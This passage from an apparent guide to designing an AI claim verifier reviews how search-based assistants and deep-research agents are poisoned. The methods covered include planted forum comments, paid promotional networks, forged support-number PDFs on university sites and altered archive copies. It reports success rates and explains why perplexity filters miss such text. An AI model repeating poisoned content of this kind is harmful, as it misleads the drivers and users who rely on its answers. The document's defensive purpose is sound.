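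In another test, Liu and colleagues wrote pairs of conflicting articles about little-known places. They posted one article in each pair on a site that the tools often cited and the other on a site that the tools rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site appeared in answers sooner. The most successful of the less-cited sites needed 20 posts to get any response. On a WordPress site that the researchers hosted themselves, 40 posts got no citations within a week.

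This seems to contradict the previous section, where Germain succeeded with one page on his own site, and Guerra and colleagues succeeded with many of their pages on new sites.

The most likely explanation is that the search engines hadn't indexed the WordPress site, as probably happened with the sites that Guerra and colleagues didn't submit to Google. If so, publishing 40 posts instead of one would have made no difference. Germain's site belonged to a working journalist and was probably already in Google's index.

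The WordPress posts also contradicted an article on a well-cited site that at least one tool had already picked up, whereas nobody disputed Germain's ranking until he exposed it. Most of the ten tools were Chinese, and some strongly favored their owners' platforms. Liu and colleagues didn't test every combination of topic and site, and they warn against turning their results into a rule about how many posts on one site equal one on another.

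The 40 failures are therefore poor evidence that self-hosted pages are harmless. A verifier with an allowlist would reject an unknown WordPress site anyway, but it would accept the forum post on the council's site, which is the kind of placement that worked.

### Thirteen words added to an existing page

An attacker can add to an existing page instead of starting a new one. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examines programs that split a question into many web searches and write a report with citations. Verifiers that turn a claim into sub-questions work similarly.

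Even if such a program runs many searches, a single page can still mislead it, because related questions often lead to the same few pages. One of the agents, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners. An attacker can find a page like that with ordinary searches and add a comment to it, without knowing exactly what the agent will ask.

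The researchers tested this on three open-source agents, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink, with 176 questions on 11 topics. Their software sat between the agent and the search service, and whenever a chosen page came up, it added about 13 words to the short extract shown with the result. They didn't post anything online. For questions about Mexican food in Austin, Texas, the added words recommended Sol Azteca, a restaurant that doesn't exist. Co-STORM's report then called it "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit thread.

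With one altered page per topic, the results were:

| Outcome | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| The altered page reached the agent | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| The report cited the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| The report named the invented entity | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| The report named it, counting only runs that the altered page reached | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

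The study's best-known figure, 38–51%, comes from the bottom row. It is the share of reports that named the invented entity, counting only runs in which the search found the altered page. The abstract omits that condition and wrongly describes the figure as the share of generated reports that *cited* the attacker's content. Search Engine Land's *A 13-word edit can steer what deep-research AI agents recommend* states the condition correctly. Over all runs, the attack got the invented name into 22–37% of reports.

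The lower range estimates an attacker's overall chance of success on topics like these. The higher one is more relevant if the attacker also proposes the claim, since they can word it so that the search finds their page.

### How realistic the simulation was

Adding the sentence to the search extract favours the attacker, because a search engine picks only a couple of dozen words from a page and may not pick a new comment at the bottom of a long thread. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran another test in which the agents received whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with about 130 words of false text at the end. This time they altered up to three pages per topic. The invented name appeared in 18–31% of all reports, although the false text made up less than 4% of what the agents had retrieved.

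Neither test included moderators, who might delete the comment, or the delay before a search engine indexes it. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the reports, and a stronger one might respond differently. The commercial agents also choose their sources differently. On the same questions, 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research were to user-generated content, but only 3 of 748 from OpenAI's equivalent were. The researchers couldn't test the attack on either without publishing false material.

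The subject also mattered. When the altered page reached an agent, an invented roadside-assistance company got into 45–100% of reports, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency got into 0–30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models are more cautious about unknown cryptocurrencies. A model might not be cautious about a new weight limit for a small bridge, because it is as unremarkable as a roadside-assistance company.

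After the first version of the study appeared, moderators of some Reddit forums about dietary supplements said people were already trying such attacks there. Zhang and colleagues then simulated one on Co-STORM, using 460 questions adapted from these forums. Co-STORM produced 46 reports (10%) that named a non-existent compound.

Like the earlier experiments on search tools, none of these tests asked for a verdict on a claim.

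### Why the text filters failed

A common filter against planted text measures perplexity, or how unpredictable a passage is to a language model. It works against attacks that use a program to search for odd strings of words that manipulate a model, because those strings read like gibberish. It can miss planted text that reads normally, such as a sentence recommending a restaurant.

Zhang and colleagues compared 300 altered extracts with 300 genuine ones of similar length, using perplexity and two related measures. Given a randomly chosen pair of one altered and one genuine extract, the best measure would identify the altered one 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The altered extracts were less surprising than the genuine ones because a language model had written the additions and real Reddit users write unevenly. A filter that removes surprising text would therefore mostly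 remove real people's posts.

Checking the finished report didn't help either. A report with a planted recommendation resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on differently worded questions resembled each other, as expected when the attack changes only a sentence or two. In practice, a verifier also has no clean version to compare with.

These tests don't cover one kind of filter, a language model that screens each extract for manipulation. The researchers calculated that screening only user-generated content this way would add 7–11% to the number of model calls. They don't report how well it would work. It might catch advertising, but "the limit is 18 tonnes" has the same style as "the limit is 7.5 tonnes", so a screen that reads only the text can't tell which is true.

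### What is lost without user-generated content

Blocking sites where anyone can post stops attacks through those sites. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, Co-STORM didn't search for replacements, and its average number of sources per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. The average grade a model gave the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of five, and the sources became slightly less varied.

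According to the abstract, blocking "degrades the quality of generated reports", but on these measures the loss is tiny. The researchers argue that the measures miss what matters, because the grades mainly reflect how well the model writes, and a reader may want first-hand experience that only a forum has. That is plausible for restaurants and dating apps. A verifier checking a bridge's weight limit would lose very little without the forum posts, because the council sets the limit and residents can only report it. Residents might still be the first to mention that a sign has changed.

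A list of eight domains also misses most user-generated content, such as comments on newspaper sites, posts on company help forums and files that people upload to university websites.

### Forged support numbers on university and government sites

Fraudsters already use such uploads. ZeroFox (2025), a security company, found PDF files with fake customer-service numbers on the websites of American universities and Pennsylvania's gambling regulator. Similar text appeared on Goodreads, a book review site. In *SEO Poisoning*, a post on the company's blog, Bullock reports that ZeroFox analysts searched for a travel company's phone number and found a forged support document on a University of Michigan file share among the top results. Many of the files were titled with a customer's question, such as how to speak to someone at a given company. According to Bullock, Google and its Gemini assistant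 presented one of the fake numbers as genuine.

Two other companies describe much the same scheme. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* reports that AI features in search engines sometimes listed fake support numbers for the payment services Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App as the place to report fraud. Gizmodo reports that Aurascape, which sells security for AI systems, found scam numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, and that they appeared there partly because of spam on government and university sites.

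The companies that reported these findings have an interest in the problem. ZeroFox, for instance, uses its blog post to promote its service for removing such material. None of the accounts gives the share of answers that contained a fake number. ZeroFox says the models repeated the numbers because the same text appeared many times on respectable hosts, but it describes no experiment that separates the effect of the host from that of the repetition. The evidence that the files exist is stronger, because ZeroFox names the sites and three companies found similar material.

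ZeroFox describes fraudsters uploading files to parts of these sites that accept files from outsiders. In Graphika's cases, the scammers had broken into parts of sites that ran on WordPress. A verifier can refuse files from an upload area, but an intruder may be able to put a page in the same place as the real ones.

### Paying someone else to post

Many businesses now pay for mentions in AI answers. Liu and colleagues found 13 companies that advertise this service, called generative engine optimisation. They made one purchase, paying a vendor $14 to publicise a fictitious method of medical imaging. Within 28 minutes of the payment, the vendor had published 13 posts on five Chinese sites. An hour later, the chatbot Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated details that had not appeared in any answer before the purchase.

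This was one purchase from one vendor, and it fooled one tool, so it can't be used to estimate a success rate. It does show a way around the barriers in the first table. The vendor placed four posts on Toutiao by using accounts that had already been posting about unrelated businesses. A new account can't do this without a following.

In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped a much larger operation of this kind. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company and noted which accounts published them. Then they searched for other clients those accounts promoted, found more accounts that promoted the same clients, and repeated the process. They counted an account as part of the network if it wrote about several clients, shared near-identical titles with another account, or was one of several accounts that promoted the same client within a day.

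The search found 3,755 accounts on three Chinese platforms. The researchers analysed 1,985 of them, which had published 466,357 articles that appeared to be disguised advertisements. Only the two articles the researchers ordered were certainly paid for, and they inferred the rest from posting patterns. A person checked 72 accounts and found that 60 of the 65 the rule had accepted seemed to belong to the network. But the sample contained only seven ordinary accounts, and the rule had wrongly accepted five of them.

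Hardly anyone follows these accounts. On Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, the median account had nine followers. Their articles reach people through search engines and AI assistants instead. Many of the accounts have names that sound like news outlets or experts, and they mix reposted news with the advertising.

Tang and colleagues asked nine assistants to recommend products or services in categories that the network advertises. They then looked at 1,580 pages that the answers cited:

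- Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of them.
- Adding likely copies on other sites raised the share to 7.2%.
- Adding every page that mentioned the client in question raised it to 20%, but that includes genuine coverage.

The researchers chose these questions because the network targets them, so the shares would be lower for questions in general. The shares also don't show that the articles changed the answers. In a second set of questions, the assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers and the leading brand in each category in 68%. Clients that had published more weren't named more often. This is somewhat reassuring because more posts did bring more citations in the Sohu experiment, but that experiment measured citations rather than recommendations.

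A public record from an authority seems to have resisted the poisoning well. The network had published articles defending a stock-advice firm that a regulator had punished. When Tang and colleagues asked whether the firm was reliable, 19 of 25 answers still mentioned the penalty.

Tang and colleagues advise assistants to consider the history of the account that published a page as well as the site that hosts it. The wording and format of the articles changed after a television exposé in March 2026, but the accounts kept posting in coordinated bursts. An allowlist can apply the same idea by approving parts of a domain rather than all of it.

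### Approving part of a site

An allowlist entry can name a section of a site, an author or a type of page. For the Mill Lane verifier, some entries might look like this:

| Site | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| The council's website | Notices in the highways section, and files that those notices link to | Forum posts and all other uploads |
| A local newspaper | The text of articles by its staff | Readers' comments, sponsored articles |
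| A video platform | Videos from the council's own account | All other accounts, and replies under the council's videos |
| A university | Pages published by the civil engineering department | Personal pages and file shares |

When the search returns a page, the verifier applies the entry in four steps:

1. It follows any redirects and checks that the final address is on the approved site.
2. It checks that the page is in an approved section.
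3. If several people can publish there, it checks the author.
4. It extracts the approved part of the page and passes only that to the language model.

The verifier should ignore a page that fails any step, not count it as evidence against the claim. Otherwise, an attacker could discredit a true statement by repeating it on the forum.

The fourth step also excludes the extracts that search engines show with their results. An extract may come from a comment even when the page itself is an official notice. If a verifier can't open the page to check who wrote the text, it should leave the text out. Reddit, for example, blocks simple requests for its pages, so by default the agents in the Cornell study read only the extracts.

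The rule about linked files would have stopped the forged support document in Michigan, assuming no official page linked to it. A link from an approved notice suggests that somebody at the council chose the file. But the rule also excludes genuine documents that staff uploaded and never linked to, and it offers no protection if an intruder can edit the notice.

### Where the finer rules break down

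Trusting only certain sections of a site works best when the site keeps official and public material apart. If a council stores all its PDFs in one folder, the verifier can't use the address to distinguish engineers' documents from residents' objections to a planning application. Excluding comments requires a rule for each site's layout, because the verifier has to detect where the article ends. When it can't, rejecting the page is safer than guessing.

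Anyone can call an account "Mill Lane Highways", so a reviewer approving an author should reach the account through a link on the council's own website and record in the entry the permanent account number that many platforms use internally. The account can still change hands later. Tang and colleagues found 69 accounts that had resumed posting after at least a year of silence to publish advertisements. If an approved author has been silent for a long time or suddenly changes subject, a verifier can suspend the approval until a person has looked at the account.

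Wikipedia doesn't fit this scheme because an article has no single author, and anyone may have written the sentence in question. Approving an article as a "page type" would mean approving everyone who edits it later.

### The work of keeping the rules current

Each finer rule can go out of date. Suppose an allowlist has 200 sites with three approved sections each, and a reviewer needs ten minutes to check a section. One full review takes 100 hours. A company could do this every year, but a volunteer project probably couldn't, and would do better with a list of 30 sites that it can keep current.

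Websites also change between reviews. If the council moves its highways notices in a redesign, the old rule matches nothing and the verifier returns "not verified" for true claims, which is inconvenient but fairly safe. It is worse if the council opens comments under its notices, or lets community groups publish in a section that used to be staff only, because the verifier would keep accepting everything there.

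A simple automatic test catches some cases where the verifier wrongly rejects official pages or accepts public posts. For every approved section, the reviewer saves the address of one official page that the verifier should accept and, where possible, one public post that it should reject. The verifier checks both every night. If it rejects the official page, the site has probably moved it. If it accepts the public post, the rule has become too loose, and the verifier should stop using that site until someone fixes the entry. The test won't detect a newly opened comment section, which the reviewer can only find by looking at the site.

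Logging rejected pages helps people decide what to investigate. If the verifier has rejected 40 pages from the council's planning section in a month and most are official documents, that section should be reviewed. If it keeps rejecting forum posts about one small bridge, somebody should find out who is writing them.

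## Choosing which references may settle a claim

Even a narrow allowlist entry gives a page the same standing on every question. A verifier should rely on the council's highways notices for the lorry weight limit on Mill Lane bridge, but they are a poor guide to whether the council maintains its bridges well. The verifier therefore also needs rules about which references can settle which claims. Wikipedia's editors have argued over such rules for years and publish what they decide.

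### Wikipedia's graded list

Since 2018 the English Wikipedia has kept what editors call the perennial sources list, which grades news outlets, databases and other publishers by how far an article may rely on them. Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Perennial sources* introduces the list as an information page, not a policy, and limits it to sources that editors have discussed repeatedly. It has five grades:

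| Grade | What it means for an editor | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Usable for facts in most cases | BBC, CNN, Bloomberg News |
| No consensus | Depends on the claim and the context | China Daily, BuzzFeed |
| Generally unreliable | Normally avoid | *Bild*, blogs on Blogger |
| Deprecated | Not for facts, though attributed opinions may be allowed | *Daily Mail*, Grokipedia |
| Blacklisted | Wikipedia blocks links unless someone has approved them | Breitbart News, Change.org |

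Wikipedia's deprecated sources page explained in 2021 that the software may warn registered editors who cite a deprecated source and automatically undo the edit if the editor has no account. Baigutanova and colleagues found in 2023 that the median citation to a source lasted less than a third as long once editors had deprecated or blacklisted the source. A verifier that reads Wikipedia articles therefore already gets some benefit from Wikipedia's list of deprecated sources.

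To change a grade, editors start a discussion on a public noticeboard. If the question is contentious, they hold a "request for comment", a formal debate that any editor can join, and an experienced editor then judges what the participants agreed on. In 2024, about 120 editors spent two months debating the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism. They graded it generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, but editors still accept it on hate groups and extremism in the United States. They trust its database of hate symbols on whether a symbol exists, but not on the symbol's history. News reports described the outcome as a ban, but according to The Wikipedian's *Did Wikipedia "ban" the Anti-Defamation League?*, that is an overstatement.

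Many grades are this specific. The *New York Post* has a better grade for entertainment than for other news, and Behind the Voice Actors is reliable only on who played which role. A verifier that stores one grade per domain loses these distinctions. A verifier that reads only the grade can also misread an entry. In mid-2025 Science-Based Medicine, a site that examines medical claims, had the grade "no consensus", but its summary in *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/7*, another part of the list, began with the statement that it was generally reliable.

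### CNET's three grades

The technology site CNET has three grades, and the one that applies depends on when it published the article. Wikipedia's perennial sources list, in *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/2*, gives these reasons:

- **Before October 2020:** CNET is generally reliable on technology.
- **October 2020 to October 2022:** There is no consensus. Red Ventures, a marketing company, had bought the site, and its executives pressed writers to treat advertisers more favourably in news and reviews.
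- **From November 2022:** CNET is generally unreliable. It had begun using an AI tool to write articles meant to rank well in searches. The tool produced more than 70 finance articles, and CNET corrected over half of them.

Editors downgraded CNET in February 2023, after journalists at Futurism and The Verge exposed the AI articles. By then CNET had been declining under Red Ventures for more than two years. A verifier that followed the list in December 2022 would probably have trusted CNET as much as in 2019.

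Grades can also be slow to recover. Ziff Davis, another publisher, bought CNET in August 2024. Ten months later the site was still graded "generally unreliable", with a note that the reasons might no longer apply. Other grades rest on much older discussions. The discussion behind the grade for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, dates from 2015, and the list marks it as stale. A verifier can use these dates to decide which grades a person should review.

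Applying CNET's grades also requires knowing each article's publication date, which a publisher can change. Red Ventures began deleting thousands of old CNET articles in 2023, so some of the reliable articles may survive only in archives.

### Trying the list on earlier deceptions

A verifier that accepts evidence only from sources the list grades as generally reliable would ignore Grokipedia's errors. It would also reject a fake press release on Blogger, which an attacker might use to get around Stoner's test for new domains.

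Copied errors are harder to stop. The list now grades *Bild* as generally unreliable, but when *Bild* copied the invented name Wilhelm from Wikipedia in 2009, Spiegel Online copied it too. In *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 404* (2023), Wikipedia editors discussed the similar problem of whether a statement from a weak outlet becomes usable once a good one repeats it. One editor argued that it does, because the BBC's decision to publish something counts as an endorsement. Others objected that the *Daily Mail* had a record of fabricating quotes. If a BBC article attributes a statement to the *Daily Mail*, a verifier should apply the *Daily Mail*'s grade unless the BBC reports having checked the statement itself.

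The list doesn't cover 6nimmt.com or Germain's page on hot dogs, because editors had never had reason to argue about either site. Most council websites are missing for the same reason. If the verifier accepts unlisted sites, attackers only need to use a new one. If it rejects them, it also rejects the council's notice about Mill Lane bridge. American military intelligence grades a source F when it has too little history to judge, and E when it has a history of false information. A verifier should likewise treat an unlisted site as unknown and decide on other grounds whether it can settle the claim.

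Wikipedia doesn't accept its own articles as sources, so a verifier that follows the list consistently would have to stop using Wikipedia as a reference and read the works its articles cite.

### Edits and disputes that carry over

The list is a set of wiki pages, so if a verifier reads it live, somebody who changes a grade for five minutes also changes which evidence the verifier accepts during that time. It is safer to import the list on a fixed schedule and have a person approve every changed grade, using the linked discussion to check that editors agreed on it.

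A slower attack would influence the discussion. Someone with several accounts would have little effect among 120 editors, but might decide the grade of a trade magazine that only six people discuss. The discussions are public, so a verifier's operator can see how many people took part, though not always who they were.

Honest disagreements carry over too. In Reason's *Can You Trust Wikipedia?* (2026), Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger argues that the left has come to dominate the site. His fellow co-founder, Jimmy Wales, rejects the idea that activists have taken it over. Sanger also objects to several source grades and, according to The Signpost, the Wikipedia community's newspaper, has proposed abolishing source blacklists. *How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda*, an essay by a critic, points to how many mainstream American news outlets have the top grade.

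That count can't show whether the grades are unfair, because outlets may differ in accuracy as well as politics. Somebody would have to compare error rates for outlets on both sides, with people both sides trust identifying the errors. Until then, using the list in a verifier means taking a position in this dispute, at least on political claims, though the dispute matters much less for claims about weight limits.

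A source's grade can also be disputed while a verifier is using it. CBS News was graded generally reliable on Wikipedia in mid-2025, but a year later editors were debating its reliability under new leadership. The Wikipedia Flood's *Wikipedia Editors Debate* (2026), a post on a blog hostile to Wikipedia, links to the request for comment, which was still open in early August 2026. A verifier could mark such a source as disputed and require a second source for any claim that the dispute affects.

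A verifier should ignore a badly graded source, as it ignores a rejected forum post, and not count it as evidence against the claim. It also shouldn't treat the source's omission of a detail as evidence that the detail is false. Wikipedia's guidance on *China Daily*, which the Chinese Communist Party owns, includes this warning.

### Ratings by companies and language models

Commercial services also rate news outlets. NewsGuard employs people to assess accuracy, transparency and editorial independence, and Media Bias/Fact Check assigns high, medium or low credibility. These assessments take time. A language model is a tempting substitute because it can give an opinion on any site within seconds.

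In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) tested how closely such opinions match the human ratings. They started with 7,715 English-language news sites and kept the 2,302 that were still active and had enough text on their home pages. They gave the text of each home page to three models from 2024 and asked whether the outlet was reliable, without defining "reliable" or letting the models search the web.

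The models matched NewsGuard's rating for 85–97% of the sites it rates as unreliable. They did worse on the sites it rates as reliable, and GPT-4o mini classified 33% of those as unreliable. A similar error rate would remove about 100 newspapers from an allowlist of 300 reputable ones.

The researchers also compared the models' answers for 977 sites with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. The answers matched the ratings for more than 90% of the sites at either end of its scale. In the middle, GPT-4o mini classified 75% of sites as unreliable, Llama 3.1 classified 66% as unreliable, and Gemini 1.5 Flash split them almost evenly. A verifier that used these scores would therefore depend heavily on its choice of model for the outlets that are hardest to judge.

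The errors also had a political pattern. Loru and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 40 sites from each combination of political leaning and NewsGuard rating. All three models classified reliable right-leaning sites as unreliable substantially more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Even if NewsGuard is biased against the right, that wouldn't explain this result, because it had rated these right-leaning sites reliable.

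The models' explanations suggest that they relied partly on tone. They associated reliable sites with neutral language and local news, and unreliable ones with sensationalism and conspiracy. They also picked out words such as "Trump" and "Biden" from unreliable home pages. An attacker can easily write a false page about a bridge that shows none of these signs of unreliability.

These results don't support adding a site to an allowlist based on a model's score. Newer models may do better, and a model that could search the web might find out who runs a site. A low score is more useful, as a reason for someone to review the site, provided they know about the models' political skew.

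### Investigating the source before judging the claim

Schlichtkrull wants assistants to do this kind of investigation themselves. He proposes five steps: choose which claims need checking, search for evidence, assess the sources, reach a verdict and explain it to the user. He calls the third step source criticism, a term from historical research, and notes that automated fact-checkers have traditionally left it out. Earlier classifiers scored sources by their writing style. In Schlichtkrull's version, the assistant runs a second search for evidence about the source, such as who owns it and whether it has published falsehoods.

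His test with 60 manipulative documents gives some support for the idea. Averaged over the 19 models, these are the shares of documents that a model passed on to the user:

- 88.6% with no help
- 39% with a fact-check of the content
- 15% with a critical description of the source
- Under 5% with both

General advice to be sceptical did much less. Schlichtkrull tried Grok 3 with xAI's published official instructions, which tell the model not to trust sources blindly. It passed on 65% of the documents, compared with 70% when he removed the cautious lines, a difference of three documents.

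However, the descriptions of the sources were written for the experiment, knowing that each document was deceptive. A real assistant would have to find such information itself, and there may be none about a site registered last week. The test also included no honest documents, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models, repeated none of the deceptive content once it had a description of the source. It may have judged all 60 sources correctly, or it may reject any source that somebody criticises.

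If the second explanation is right, source criticism gives attackers a new method. They could publish a convincing article about errors in the council's highways notices and wait for the verifier to find it. The verifier should therefore apply the same standards to evidence about a source as to evidence about the claim.

### Matching the reference to the claim

Ratings describe a publisher's general record, but for many everyday claims it is more useful to ask who is in a position to know. A company decides its own telephone number, so its contact page can settle what the number is, even if no one has rated the site. The official register can settle the text of a law. A scientific paper can settle what its authors found, but later reviews are a better guide to whether the finding holds up.

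Here is how a verifier for lorry drivers might treat five claims:

| Claim | May settle it | May only support it | Abstain when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breakdown service's helpline has a certain number | The contact page on the company's confirmed website | Business directories, news articles | Nobody has confirmed which website belongs to the company |
| Drivers must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours at the wheel | The version of the regulation now in force, from the official register | Government guidance, law firms' summaries | The register hasn't yet included recent amendments |
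| A short nap makes tired drivers less likely to drift out of lane | Later reviews that combine several studies | A single paper, a university press release | There is only one small study, or the reviews disagree |
| Mill Lane bridge carries 18 tonnes | The council's current traffic order or highways notice | Local news, a photograph of the sign | The notice has no date, or the sign shows another figure |
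| One manufacturer's tyres last longer than its rivals' | Independent tests with published methods | The manufacturer's own tests | All the evidence comes from the manufacturer |

These rules change how the verifier handles conflicting evidence. The AVeriTeC program would return "conflicting" here, but the rule for bridges lets the council's notice of a 7.5-tonne limit settle the claim. The verifier therefore rejects the entry, no matter how many other pages give 18 tonnes. If it can't find the notice, it abstains, even if it finds more forum posts.

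The verifier still has to identify the right source, as the forged support numbers show. In Schlichtkrull's test, documents from fake charities were the most successful, with models relaying 99.5% of them, compared with 71.4% of those about finance. A fake charity's official source is its own website, so before accepting it, the verifier needs a link from a source the attacker doesn't control, such as a government register of charities. The verifier then has to watch for a change in the website's ownership.

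### What an organisation can settle about itself

A first-party source is one that writes about itself. It is authoritative about what it decides, such as its prices, opening hours or rules, and less authoritative about facts that its decisions can't change. A council can settle what a bridge's legal weight limit is, because it sets that limit. Its announcement that the bridge is strong enough doesn't settle the matter, and it may have reasons to postpone an expensive inspection. A tyre manufacturer knows better than anyone which sizes it sells, but has an obvious interest in how long people think its tyres last.

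First parties can also withhold information. CNET knew how it was producing its finance articles but didn't formally disclose its use of AI until other publications reported it. A verifier that treated CNET as the authority on its own methods would have found no evidence of a problem. But an organisation has little reason to invent a fault of its own, so if a manufacturer announces a recall, the verifier can normally accept that from the manufacturer alone.

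First-party material sometimes appears under another publisher's name. On Wikipedia's list, Bloomberg's news reports are acceptable, but its company profiles are acceptable only for uncontroversial facts because they generally come from press releases. The list grades BroadwayWorld, a theatre site, as generally unreliable, partly because it presents press releases as journalism. If such a page repeats the manufacturer's figure for tyre life, the verifier should treat it as the manufacturer's own claim.

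Someone who proposes an entry can also word it so that an easier rule applies. "The manufacturer says its tyres last longest" is a claim about what the manufacturer says, so the manufacturer's website settles it. But the assistant could later shorten the entry and tell a driver that the tyres last longest. To prevent this, the verifier can apply the stricter rule to the manufacturer's statement itself, or the assistant can store "the manufacturer says" as a part of the entry that it must always repeat.

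## Checking against saved copies of a reference

A verifier can settle the weight limit on Mill Lane bridge by reading the council's highways notice, but the council can edit the notice the next day. If someone later asks why the assistant gives drivers a particular figure, a stored web address leads only to the current version of the page. Pinning means tying a check to one identified version of a reference, so people can go back to the text the verifier used.

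### Revision numbers, archive copies and hashes

A verifier can pin a reference by recording the number of a Wikipedia revision, by linking to a copy in a web archive, or by computing a cryptographic hash of the file it received. Each proves something different:

| Pin | What it shows | Who has to be honest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia revision number | The article's text between one edit and the next | The Wikimedia Foundation | Parts of the displayed page aren't stored in the revision |
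| Archive copy | What the archive received from an address on a given date | The archive's operator | The operator can alter or remove the copy |
| Cryptographic hash | Whether a file is identical to an earlier one | Whoever kept the hash | Nobody can recover the text from it |

Wikipedia numbers every saved edit, and a URL containing that number leads to the same version even after later edits. Only the article's own text stays the same, though. Images and templates (blocks of content that many articles share) appear in their current form. A figure in the summary box may come from Wikidata, a separate database, so it can change without a new revision of the article. Administrators can also hide a revision, for instance because it contains libel. A verifier avoids these problems if it saves the text it read along with the number.

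A common hash, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a value usually written as 64 characters. Changing 7.5 to 18 anywhere in the file produces a completely different value. A matching hash shows that the content has not changed since somebody recorded the hash, but not that it was true then. If the verifier hashed a page while it gave the limit as 18 tonnes, the false page will keep passing the check and the corrected page will fail it.

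### The archive that altered its own copies

The website archive.today saves a copy of a web page when a user requests one. Nobody has publicly established who runs it. Sims reports in *Wikipedia may remove nearly 700,000 links after Archive.today DDoS fallout* that Wikipedia editors relied on it because it often worked better than the Internet Archive, the non-profit behind the Wayback Machine. *Hundreds of thousands of links*, from heise online, reports that the English Wikipedia had about 695,000 links to archive.today on around 400,000 pages by February 2026.

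The dispute began in January 2026, when archive.today's CAPTCHA page, which asks visitors to prove that they are human, contained code that attacked Jani Patokallio's blog by making visitors' browsers send it repeated requests. Patokallio had tried in 2023 to find out who was behind the archive. Wikipedia editors opened a formal debate on 7 February about whether to keep linking to the archive, as Mitchsavl recounts in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* for The Signpost.

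On 18 February, while the debate was still open, evidence emerged that the operator had also changed saved pages. In a copy of someone else's blog post, Patokallio's name had replaced another person's, so he appeared to have commented there. According to Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today over bizarre DDOS attack*, the copies later reverted to their original wording. By then, one editor had posted archived links to the altered versions. Without such outside copies, anyone who checked archive.today after the reversal would have found nothing wrong.

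More than 200 editors took part in the debate, which closed on 20 February. They agreed to stop using the service, remove the existing links and eventually block new ones. According to the closing statement, quoted in Slashdot's *Wikipedia Blacklists Archive.today, Starts Removing 695,000 Archive Links*, the reasons were the attack and the altered pages, and editors can replace most of the links.

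The main objection was that some sources survive only on archive.today. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that 15% of the links are irreplaceable, which would be about 104,000. In the comments under Mitchsavl's article, one editor called the ban censorship. Another argued that a single unusual incident didn't show a general willingness to tamper. The same editor complained that the debate had closed just over seven hours after the report of altered pages, though Mitchsavl's dates suggest a longer gap. Mitchsavl replied that an operator who would alter pages in a personal feud might use an automated tool to alter many more.

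Several editors had looked for a compromise, such as copying archive.today's pages to Wikipedia's own platform without the code. That would have preserved the sources, but the copies would also have included any alterations nobody had found.

The objectors have a better case on subjects like a bridge's weight limit. The known changes served a personal feud, and the operator of archive.today has no obvious interest in lorry weight limits, so an old council notice saved there is probably accurate. But a verifier can't know which subjects the operator cares about. An archive is also a reference that someone controls, so an allowlist should include it only after somebody has considered who runs it and what they might want to change. The verifier can still use a doubtful archive to find out that a document once existed, then look for the document elsewhere.

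Publishers can also limit which copies an archive has available. Techdirt reported in June 2026, citing an analysis by Nieman Lab, that more than 340 local American news sites were limiting the Internet Archive's access. Those are the kind of sites that report on small bridges. An archive may also shut down, and archive.today's operator described it in 2021 as "doomed to die at any moment". A verifier should therefore save its own copy when it checks a reference, and use a public archive for a second copy that somebody else controls.

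### Changing what an archived page displays

An outsider can sometimes change what readers see in an archive without changing the stored page. Web pages often load images and code from other domains. If an archive didn't save one of these files, a browser opening the saved page may request the file from the live web.

In 2017, Lerner, Kohno and Roesner showed in *Rewriting History* that an attacker can change what visitors see on an archived page without altering the copy in the archive's database. They used the Wayback Machine's 2011 copy of reuters.com, which loaded a file from projecthaile.com, a domain that no longer had an owner. The researchers bought the domain and supplied their own file, which replaced a headline and images for everyone who opened the archived page. They turned the attack off after confirming that it worked. Usually only the owner of one particular domain can carry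 out such an attack, but the researchers found that a large fraction of archived pages were vulnerable to at least one of their methods.

In response, the Internet Archive began sending browsers an instruction, called a Content Security Policy, not to load files from outside the archive. It also added a list showing when it captured each part of a page. The list helps against another version of the attack, in which somebody gets the archive to save a new file that fills a gap in an old page. A reader who opens the list can see, for example, that part of a 2011 page dates from 2017.

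These changes didn't end the problem. Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025), in *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, tested eight archives against a different attacker, a website owner who prepares a page before an archive saves it. On seven, including the Wayback Machine, the researchers could still change how the archived copies of their own pages looked. One common reason was that the archives applied their protective instructions to only some of their pages.

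The exception was archive.today, which removes all working code from the pages it saves and so best resisted changes by outsiders. But a few months after the study came out, its own operator changed saved pages.

A website could also make any of the eight archives save a page that looked different from the one ordinary visitors saw. The researchers notified the archives in April 2025, and seven replied. Perma.cc, which Harvard's library runs, had released several fixes by the time the paper appeared. The Internet Archive and archive.today were still discussing fixes with the researchers.

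For important uses, Rosenthal (2017), in *Attacking (Users Of) The Wayback Machine*, recommends relying on the stored file instead of the page a browser displays. A verifier can do this by requesting the file and not running its code, so later changes to the display don't affect the verdict. However, the verifier then misses any text the code would have added, and a page can be written to give one figure with its code running and another without. If the two readings disagree about the weight limit, the verifier should abstain.

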